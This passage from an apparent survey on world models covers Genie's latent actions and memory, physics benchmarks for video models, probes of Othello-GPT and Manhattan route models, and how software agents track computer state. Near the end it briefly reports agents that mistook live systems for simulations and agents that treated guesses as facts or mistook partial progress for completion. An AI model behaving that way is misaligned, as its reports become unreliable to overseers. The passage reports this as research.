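During training, a network called a latent action model learned to describe the change between frames with one of eight codes. Its encoder received the frames so far and the next frame, and chose a code. A decoder then had to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that code alone. Eight options carry only 3 bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so the encoder does best by using the code only for changes the decoder can't predict from the earlier frames. The decoder can predict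 scenery that keeps scrolling, so in a platform game the code mostly describes what the player did.

After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded the encoder and let a person pick the codes. The codes had no labels, so a new player had to try them to learn which one meant "jump", but a code tended to keep its meaning from one scene to another. Bruce and colleagues also used Genie's codes to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a game outside the training set, and trained an agent to imitate the expert. With as few as 200 examples to match the codes to real buttons, the agent did as well as one trained on the true actions.

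However, the training objective doesn't single out an agent's actions. It rewards the code for capturing any change that the decoder can't predict from past frames. In a video of a kitchen, that could be a hand reaching for the mug, but also a shaking camera or somebody switching on a light. The method also has a version of the problem with skilled operators. If every player jumps at every gap, the decoder can predict the jump from the gap, so the code doesn't need to record it. Platform games suit the method because there is one character on screen and players differ in what they do with it.

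### An object that leaves the picture and returns

Suppose the mug on the counter has a chipped handle, and the camera turns to the window and later turns back. No pixel shows the mug while the camera faces the window, so if the chip is still there when the mug reappears, something other than the current frame must have carried that information.

The simplest way for a model to retain what has left the picture is to keep a window of past frames. The first Genie's window held 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at ten frames per second. If a mug on a counter is out of the picture for longer than that, the model no longer has any record of it and fills the counter with whatever usually stands on counters. Willison (2024) describes this problem in Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft generated by a model from Decart and Etched. Whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground,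 the model replaced the old surroundings with new ones. GameNGen, Google's generated version of the shooting game Doom, lost track of unseen enemies after a few seconds, according to heise online's *Genie 3*.

Genie 3's visual memory reaches back up to one minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter show trees beside a building that go out of view and look the same when they return. They call this consistency emergent because the model has no built-in map for storing the trees. A chipped mug that leaves the picture for 40 seconds should therefore look the same when it returns, but after 90 seconds it may not, unless the model has some other way to carry the information forward.

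Besides the limited length of the window, errors can accumulate because each generated frame becomes input for the next. Suppose each frame has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently altering the mug's handle. At 24 frames per second, the chance that the handle is unchanged after a minute is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24%, and after two minutes it is about 6%. A real model does better if it can correct itself using an early frame, but it can only do this while that frame is still in the window. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this accumulation of errors is why generating a world frame by frame is harder than generating a whole video at once.

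A longer window increases the computation needed to generate every frame, so some researchers add a separate memory. *WorldMem* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) stores old frames together with the camera's position and the time. When the camera turns back to the counter, the system looks up stored frames whose field of view overlaps with the new one and gives them to the generator. If the system knows where the camera is, the chipped mug can now reappear after ten minutes, but only as it looked when the frames were stored.

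A model with an explicit three-dimensional representation of a scene does not need to remember the view. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in a scene. Gaussian splatting builds the scene from many soft coloured blobs, each with its own position. In both methods, the mug has coordinates that stay the same while the camera faces the window. In their basic form, however, these methods represent a frozen scene, so if someone pushes the mug, another component has to work out where it goes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are far more dynamic because the model creates them frame by frame, without depending on an explicit three-dimensional representation.

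All three approaches face a harder test if the mug is rolling towards the edge of the counter when the camera turns away. Ten seconds later, it should be on the floor, probably broken. But a window or a memory bank contains a picture of the mug still rolling, and a frozen 3D scene keeps it in that position. To get this right, a model has to keep predicting what happens to the mug while it is out of view, as Dreamer's recurrent memory could in principle do. The trees in Genie 3's demonstration don't test this, because trees should stay in place.

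### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to the company's page *Genie 4*, the model generates photorealistic scenes with sound and speech, and users can type instructions to change a scene while they are in it, for example to bring in rain, move the camera or add a character.

Gemini, Google's family of language models, now helps to generate the scene. One member, Gemini Omni, bases the scene's appearance and behaviour on the real world. According to DeepMind's announcement, as quoted by NDTV (2026), Gemini rewrites each instruction to fit the surroundings and also "monitors and steers the scene" between instructions. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash handles complex events. It analyses the generated frames, divides a goal into steps, checks whether each step succeeded and changes the plan if the user interferes.

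This arrangement records information about the scene in a plan as well as in the video frames. A plan that includes "the mug is in the cupboard" can preserve that fact after the frames showing it have left the model's window, although the sentence won't preserve the shape of a chip in the mug. DeepMind regards the arrangement as an early step towards hybrid world models, which would combine the structured reasoning of code and language models with pixel-level simulation. The Indian Express quotes DeepMind as calling such models "a promising path".

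Steering a video model with text is more of a problem when the purpose is to find out what would happen. In DeepMind's robotics experiment, another model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders. If a caption reads "the gripper lifts the mug", a model trained to follow captions will tend to show the mug going up, whether or not that gripper could hold it. One prompt on DeepMind's page has a UR5, a real model of robot arm, set off tiny electric sparks by dispensing liquid into a lab plate, and the sparks appear because of the prompt rather than because of how pipettes work. The tests of Genie 3 with SIMA, DeepMind's agent for 3D worlds, avoided this problem because SIMA sent only navigation actions and Genie 3 had no access to the goal.

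DeepMind acknowledges that the model's visual details and object permanence can drift, and that this is more noticeable in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around the scene. A memory made of frames would be expected to fail under these conditions. DeepMind also says that interactions among several independent agents are still difficult and that the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

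The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit, and NDTV attributes the doubling to TechCrunch. But when DeepMind announced Genie 3 more than a year earlier, it said that model stayed consistent for "a few minutes". If both durations are right, Genie 4 keeps scenes consistent for no longer than Genie 3 did, and possibly for less time.

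The likeliest explanation is that the reports compare session lengths. The Genie 3 announcement gave two separate durations, a few minutes of consistency and a visual memory of one minute. When Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers in January 2026, it limited each session to 60 seconds, and kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* describes the change as an increase in interaction time from one minute to two. DeepMind's own page for Genie 4 promises "a few minutes of continuous interaction" and mentions neither two minutes nor a doubling. Then in November, Google's *Genie 4 is now available* raised the limit for Genie 3 to three minutes and recommended the older model to people who want longer runs. So these primary sources don't support the claim that Genie 4 stays consistent for twice as long as Genie 3. (The doubling could also refer to the one-minute visual memory, but DeepMind's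 page gives no such figure for Genie 4.)

### Looking right and obeying physics

In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, the people who lead work on Genie explain that it generates its images without a game engine, and that a user who bumps into a ball will see it roll. According to the interview, "When the model is doing a good job, it looks realistic." That is a reasonable standard for a renderer, but a ball can look realistic while rolling at the wrong speed.

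In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test that question. They filmed 66 real events, such as objects colliding or liquids pouring, recording two takes of each from three angles. A model receives the start of an event, either as several seconds of video or as a single frame, and must generate the next five seconds. The benchmark then compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos. Because no two takes of a real event are identical, a score of 100% means that the generated video matches the real one as closely as a second real take does.

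The best of the models Motamed and colleagues tested, VideoPoet, scored just under 30% on physics. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, scored about 10%, although its videos were the hardest for a multimodal language model to tell from real ones. Across the models, the researchers found no significant relation between realism and the physics score. This is good evidence that a model can generate realistic videos without getting the physics right, but the low scores partly reflect the test's design. Sora worked from a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and a model loses points if it guesses a speed that is physically possible but differs from the one in the real video.

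In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models from scratch on simulated videos of balls that move in a straight line, collide, or fly in an arc. Each model received the first few frames of a test video, enough to work out the speed, and had to predict the rest. The predictions were nearly perfect for balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger, and neither bigger models nor an increase from 30,000 to 3 million training videos made much difference.

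Kang and colleagues trained one model only on videos of fast balls, with mirrored copies so that balls moved in both directions, and then tested it on slow ones. Some of the slow balls started moving right and then reversed after a few frames, although nothing had pushed them back. A model that had learned that objects keep their velocity would not have reversed them. In another experiment, every training video showed a red ball or a blue square. When the model had to continue a video of a blue ball, the ball changed into a square. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of extracting a general rule, and that they match colour first, then size, speed and finally shape.

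### Whether scale and action data close the gap

OpenAI's report on Sora, *Video Generation Models as World Simulators* (2024), presented larger video models as a promising path to general simulators of the physical world, while acknowledging that Sora got basic interactions such as shattering glass wrong. A defender of this view could add that a model of kitchens needs to handle familiar things in new combinations, and the internet contains many combinations to learn from. It doesn't need to handle balls moving at speeds far outside its training data.

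Kang and colleagues' own data partly support this reply, because scale helped when it added variety. They also built scenes out of several kinds of objects and tested the models on combinations missing from the training set. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when the training scenes came from 6 templates, but only 10% when they came from 60.

Physics-IQ scores have also risen. Sand AI reported that the 24-billion-parameter version of its video model MAGI-1 (2025) scored about 56% when given the preceding video, but only about 30% when given a single image. The 4.5-billion-parameter version scored about 42% with the preceding video. If these self-reported figures are right, a larger model helps, but seeing how things are already moving helps more, which fits the earlier finding that velocity is hard to recover from one image of a swinging pole. A score of 56% is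 still far below that of a second real take.

These numbers are all for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how well Genie 4 performs. According to The Indian Express, DeepMind claims that Genie 4 accurately simulates collisions and aerodynamics. DeepMind's page supports its description of the model with demonstrations but gives no physics test score.

The case for action data is plausible for a different reason. Ordinary video of people lifting mugs rarely shows what would have happened with a weaker grip, whereas a robot can try both grips and record the commands. But the models of poles and carts described earlier all had complete records of their actions, and their predictions from images still went wrong within 30 steps. Action data make it possible for a model to learn what an action does, but don't guarantee that it learns this accurately enough for a long rollout.

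Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, separate three claims about video models that people often merge. A plausible model preserves the structure of the scene over time. A controllable model also predicts how that structure changes when the action changes. An actionable model measurably improves what an agent does. Physics-IQ and the experiments with balls test only plausibility, because the models tested only continue a video.

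Testing whether a video model can predict the effects of actions requires one starting scene, several different actions, and the true outcome of each. Genie 2 can generate several futures from one frame, depending on the keys the player presses, but an invented scene has no true outcomes to compare them with. A robot can provide true outcomes by pushing a real mug at the rim, putting it back, and pushing it at the base. A controllable model should predict which push tips the mug over. Wang and colleagues still list this kind of causal testing among the field's open challenges, along with consistency over long periods.

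## Maps of the world learned from text and move sequences

A model trained on text or lists of moves receives only the tokens that some hidden process produced, whereas a video model receives pictures of the scene it has to predict. The text or move model can represent the hidden process only by inferring it from the tokens.

Tracking which files exist helps a language model predict the next directory listing. It also takes less capacity than memorising every possible command history, which no model can do, because many histories leave the same files behind. However, training scores only the next token. It doesn't train the model to represent differences that don't affect its predictions, and a shortcut that works on nearly all of the training data barely raises the loss. Researchers therefore like to study small worlds, such as board games, where they know the true state after every move.

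### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs along every line through the chosen square.

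Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on Othello games. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a disc was placed, and the model's only task was to predict the next token. It received no rules or information about the board, not even that B4 is next to C4. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

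After training on random games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game with a particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new model on the rest, which had an error rate of 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe never got below 25% on the untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

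To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues changed it:

1. They gave the model part of a game and chose one square to alter, for example from white to black.
2. They adjusted the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe read the altered board.
3. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unaltered information from earlier moves and can undo the change.
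4. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. The model's original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the same altered boards. The method worked at least as well on 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the model computes its moves from the board, since no training game could have taught it what to play on an impossible board.

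The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a single weighted sum can't express that combination. Training linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's moves by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

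From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, so the internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler calculation may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are playable. Altering the internal board still changed the model's moves in these positions, so the model probably combines the board with shortcuts.

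### From places to the streets between them

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. Other probes predicted dates, such as when a historical figure had lived. The probes also worked on names left out of their training, so learning from text had arranged the models' representations of places and events roughly by position and time. (Other studies had found a similar arrangement for colours.) A world model, in the sense of something that predicts change, needs more than coordinates, which can place Paris and Lyon correctly without including any road between them.

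Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers trained on routes through Manhattan had learned its street map. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

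All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. But legal predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying rules. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole set of rules if its next-token predictions are always exactly right, allowing every legal token and no illegal one. If the predictions are only almost always right, the model may have recovered none of the rules. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards because columns are rarely full.

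Their own tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with a finite number of states. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. Researchers can therefore test a model's map without looking at its activations.

The compression test starts with two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers let the model continue the first route 30 times, using only turns it gives a probability above 1%. The model fails if it gives even one of those turns a probability of 1% or less after the second route.

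The distinction test compares two different states. The researchers list the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second. The model's distinction recall is the share of these continuations that it accepts after a route to the first state and rejects after a route to the second.

Finally, Vafa and colleagues added detours by replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn at randomly chosen steps. The model then had to find its way from there. They ran the same tests on both versions of Othello-GPT, replacing its moves with other legal ones.

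| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid without detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Manhattan, altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

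The version of Othello-GPT in which Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the board passes every test, while the championship version, with the same architecture, fails badly. The models that did well were trained on random behaviour. Shortest routes never show how to recover from a wrong turn, and strong players avoid most of the positions that bad moves lead to. Robot recordings have the same weakness when skilled operators always act alike. The successful models also had more training data, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the second Manhattan model was trained on about ten times as many routes as the first and did no better.

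Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's directions, using an algorithm that added imaginary streets only when a route couldn't follow real ones. Even the random-walk model's map was a tangle, with streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

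The evidence that a model can give good directions from an incoherent map is mixed for the random-walk model and much stronger for the two models trained on shortest routes. The random-walk model completed every route in the test with 10% detours, and 74% of routes when random turns replaced three-quarters of its choices. Its compression score also depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 1% to 0.01% raises the score to 79% and leaves distinction recall at 97%.

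The study also tested eight general language models, several of them newer than Llama 2, on puzzles that involved seating three people in three chairs according to a list of statements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different lists allowed the same seating arrangements, its answers about which further statements were possible were consistent only 21% of the time. The best of the eight, a version of Qwen 1.5, was consistent 53% of the time. All eight are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A similar test could still be used on the software agent, which should make the same predictions after two command histories that leave the same files.

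### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and also applied to problems Kepler's rules did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state that determines the planets' orbits consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer had learned to represent this state, it should quickly learn other quantities that depend on it.

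Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures what a model tends to conclude from a few examples when many conclusions would fit:

1. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the true state. For orbits, the answer was a random weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples of the task, which means training it further on the new data.
3. Record the copy's answers for other orbits.
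4. Repeat this for 100 tasks, and check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers.

The researchers compared the transformer's pattern of answers with that of a simple model given the true state, rather than scoring accuracy, because a hundred examples don't determine a single right answer. The two patterns matched poorly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

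They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor here too, even though it had the information it needed. The researchers had scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force equalled 1, which cancels the masses. The scaled force depends only on the sun's direction and the planet's relative distance from it, and both follow from coordinates the transformer had already received.

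In a larger experiment, the researchers searched for a formula that described the transformer's predictions of the force's strength. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five unrelated formulas, one of which was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For the model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

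A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer may have got the force law wrong because it could not infer the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ). However, they cite an earlier network, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, that did learn the correct law from orbits.

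The same study applied the probe to newly trained Othello models, using random yes-or-no labels for boards as the tasks. A model that generalises from the board should give the same label to two move orders that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of an untrained one. The trained transformer was worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart.

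Vafa and colleagues propose that the models group boards by their legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense for a transformer, which can see the entire list of moves at every step and recalculate any detail when it starts to matter, whereas a recurrent network has to carry such details forward in its memory. In a simpler test, where the state was a position on a short line, the transformer scored consistently below the recurrent networks.

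These results are compatible with the probes that read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly. Those probes show that the activations contain the board, and the interventions show that the model uses it to choose moves. The inductive bias probe shows that a network may still rely on something else when it learns a new task from a few examples.

### What a general agent must encode

Brooks argued that a robot that can look again has little need for an internal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with a wide enough range of goals can't do without one, under these assumptions:

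- The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. Every state can be reached from every other, and at least two actions are available.
- The agent observes the full state, and always chooses the same action for the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action with a certain result. It can also offer a choice between sequences.
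- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that action a turns state s into s′. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals and records which option it pursues. Suppose a restart brings a crashed service back 70% of the time, and the agent must commit to either at most k successes or more than k successes in 100 restarts. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. If it switches when k is about 70, the observer can conclude, without access to its activations, that its choices encode a success rate of about 70%.

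With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. Raising n to 10,001 brings it below 1 point. The proof requires competence at only a small family of these either-or goals, not at every goal the definition allows.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if that agent is optimal. Brooks's argument that looking at the current state is enough holds only if the agent never has to plan beyond the next step.

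They also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate results. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The Manhattan models don't contradict the theorem, because they don't meet its conditions. They accept only one kind of goal, a destination, and the two trained on shortest routes nearly always fail to reach it after a few detours. An agent that did meet the conditions in Manhattan would encode a perfect street map, because turning left at a given corner always leads to the same place, so every P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. The theorem also doesn't cover the orbit model, which has no actions or goals, or the agents that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found could balance a pole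 despite inaccurate rollouts, because each had learned only a single task.

An agent that meets the theorem's conditions might still fail the inductive bias probe. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, but not that the agent stores those dynamics compactly or plans with them. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the conditions, but it would be useless for a new kind of question, such as the force on a planet.

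The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a database. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent could be competent by this definition and still encode the probability as zero.

Most real agents also see only part of the state, such as a program that can observe a server only through its logs. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about the hidden part. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their claim to such agents.

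## How agents represent computers and networks

For the software agent repairing a web service, the files on the server are only part of the state. The rest includes:

- the running processes, with the memory, files and network connections they are using
- the accounts on the machine, and the permissions that determine who can read, change or run what
- settings that belong to one session, such as the current folder and the environment variables (named values that programs read as they run)
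- remote services, such as a database on another machine, each with a state of its own
- other people and programs, which may be changing any of this at the same moment

One command reveals very little of a computer's state. A directory listing gives the names in one folder, but not what the files contain or which programs have them open. A list of processes shows that the web service is running, but not whether it answers requests. A visitor to a website sees even less, because the site's database is on machines the visitor can't inspect. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define such environments as partially observable, with a hidden state that changes partly by chance.

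### How computers differ from kitchens

Computers are more deterministic than physical surroundings such as kitchens. A program that runs twice in exactly the same state, with the same input, normally produces identical output, whereas no two pushes move a mug in exactly the same way. But a working server is never in exactly the same state twice. The clock advances, the processor may run two competing processes in a different order, and a remote service may be busier than before. If a restart works 70% of the time, its outcome is effectively random to an agent that can't see these causes.

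Small errors can also matter more on a computer than in the physical world. A robot whose hand is a millimetre off will usually still grasp the mug, but one stray space in a delete command can wipe the wrong folder. A predicted screen that differs from the real one by a single character can therefore describe a very different situation.

Whether an action is reversible depends on who controls the machine. Engineers can save a complete copy of a test server and restore it after every attempt, but an agent on a live website has no such copy. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a shopping site, where a visitor can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings. Going back to the previous page doesn't undo any of these.

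A software agent can usually recheck the state of a computer with one short command. Brooks's advice to consult the world instead of a stored description is therefore often good for the agent, as long as it has permission to look and knows what to look for.

### A change that the screen does not show

Suppose the web service stopped because its disk is full, and 30 GB of the disk is a single log file. The agent runs four commands on a Linux machine:

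| Command | What the screen shows | What happens to the state |
|---|---|---|
| `df -h` (show disk space) | The disk is 100% full | Nothing changes |
| `rm service.log` (delete the log) | Nothing | The name disappears from the folder, but the 30 GB stay in use |
| `ls` (list the folder) | No `service.log` | Nothing changes |
| `df -h` | The disk is 100% full | Nothing changes |

Deleting a file on Linux removes its name, but the system frees the space only when the last process using the file closes it. Here the web service still has its log open, so restarting the service would free the 30 GB. If the agent had stopped after the third command, it would have had good reason to think the problem was solved.

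To predict the fourth screen, a model has to infer during the second command that a process is holding the file open, and then retain that fact. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*. Deleting a report prints nothing, but a later attempt to read it should produce an error. They point out that rereading earlier output may not reveal such a change, so a simulator has to infer it when it happens.

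### The context as a working belief

A language-model agent stores information about its surroundings in two main places, its weights and its context. The weights contain general knowledge, such as how Linux deletes files, and normally stay fixed while the agent works. Information it has learned about the specific server it is using is mostly in the context, the text it processes before choosing each command. This text includes the task, earlier commands and their output, and the agent's own reasoning. Because the context has a limited length, an agent on a long task may replace older parts with a context summary, a condensed record of its work so far.

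The context serves as a belief state, but usually without the probabilities. After the third command, the agent might write "deleted the log, 30 GB now free", which states a guess as a fact. In the belief formula, if a full disk has zero probability, no later observation can raise it. A language model isn't bound by this formula and can notice a contradiction, but a guess written as a fact gives it no indication that it should check.

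A summary can make the error harder to find because it may keep the conclusion and drop the evidence. If the database later fails to write, an agent whose summary lists 30 GB of free space may look for a fault in the database. Some agents have mistaken live systems for simulations, and a wrong note that a network is only a simulation could persist in the same way.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of persistence in agents' histories, which they call task-state contamination. The agents treated unsupported assumptions as facts, kept to plans that the evidence contradicted, or mistook partial progress for completion, even though the real environment gave them correct feedback. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to assess each step before the agent carried it out. If the step looked unproductive, the second model rewrote the agent's reasoning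 and command. The real machine then ran the new command, and only the rewritten version entered the history.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the success rate of a small Qwen model from 37.1% to 48.3%. Rewriting only the command, with the original reasoning left in the history, gave 39.7%, and rewriting only the reasoning gave 40.8%. The difference between 48.3% and 39.7% suggests that a mistaken interpretation does harm by staying in the history, although the second model also contributed its own skill. The experiment edited the history as it grew, so it's only indirect evidence about errors in summaries.

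### Predicting a web page before clicking

An agent can also use a language model explicitly, to predict what an action will do before taking it. WebDreamer, the system by Gu and colleagues, does this for websites:

1. A language model proposes several actions and removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes in a sentence or two how the page would change.
3. A language model grades each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The system averages the grades over several simulations.
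4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, observes the real page and starts again.

An agent shopping for a computer disk might consider clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", or typing "Disk" into the search box. WebDreamer would predict all three resulting pages and open only one.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that reacts to each page and with a tree search that tries actions on the site and backtracks. The tree search needs a site that can be reset, so it ran only on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites. There the reactive agent completed 17.6% of tasks, WebDreamer 23.6% and the tree search 26.2%. On the imitation classified-ads site, a task took the reactive agent an average of 68 seconds, WebDreamer 184 and the tree search 749. On 100 tasks from real websites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37%.

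These results used GPT-4o, now an old model, and depended on the quality of its predictions. With a much smaller model as the predictor, WebDreamer scored 17.2% on VisualWebArena, slightly worse than the agent that made no predictions. Its score rose to 21.9% after the small model was trained on 3.1 million automatically collected interactions with web pages.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. Its short descriptions leave out most of the page, so they contain enough to choose between three clicks but little to base the next prediction on. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of this kind compete well with full page code over short planning horizons but degrade fastest as the horizon grows.

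### Traces of programs and pictures of screens

Meta's Code World Model learned from records of running code, which are much more exact than descriptions of web pages. For *CWM*, the FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded their local variables, the values a function keeps while it runs, before and after each line. Each line is an action and the variables are the observation. Suppose `total` is 12, `price` is 5 and the next line is `total = total + price`. The model has to predict a record in which `total` is 17 and `price` is shown as an ellipsis because it hasn't changed.

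The traces leave out global variables and external side effects. If a line deletes a file, the local variables may not change, so a model trained only on traces would be shown no change. To partly fill this gap, the team also trained the model on 3 million recorded sessions in which an agent edited code and ran commands in containers, which are isolated software environments. They kept failed sessions because the aim was to learn how the environment responds. The model learned to predict the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, although the team left a random half of the responses out of the training loss because they were repetitive.

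CWM, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on the output half of CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what short Python functions return. This is good evidence that it can track a few variables. Predicting a server's next output is a different task, because much of what determines that output is not in the code.

*NeuralOS* (Rivard and colleagues, 2025) represents a computer through its screen. A recurrent network tracks the operating system's state from the cursor position, mouse clicks, key presses and previously generated frames, and a diffusion model then draws the next frame from that state. The lower of the recurrent network's two levels encodes the user's input and combines it with relevant parts of the last frame. The upper level processes the result and feeds it back for the next step.

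As in Dreamer, NeuralOS's memory carries forward what the current picture doesn't show, and each step takes the same amount of computation however long the session lasts. But NeuralOS has no disk. If a user saves a letter, closes it and reopens it, NeuralOS has to reproduce the text from a fixed-size memory, while a real computer would retrieve every character. *Neural Computers* (2026) groups NeuralOS with simulations of graphical interfaces, but also describes a neural system that might eventually act as the computer itself.

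### Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained language models to simulate seven kinds of environment: terminals, software projects, tool interfaces, search engines, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. The models represent even graphical screens as text, in the form of a list of the elements on display. Training had three stages:

1. **Continual pre-training.** The model learned to predict the recorded replies of real environments, together with documents on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity. Replies that mostly echoed the action contributed only 5% of their tokens to the loss.
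2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** From 7,094 selected examples, the model learned to reason in words about what an action would do before predicting the reply.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on about 92,000 examples. Nine-tenths of the reward came from a language model that graded its predictions, and one-tenth from programs that checked specific facts.

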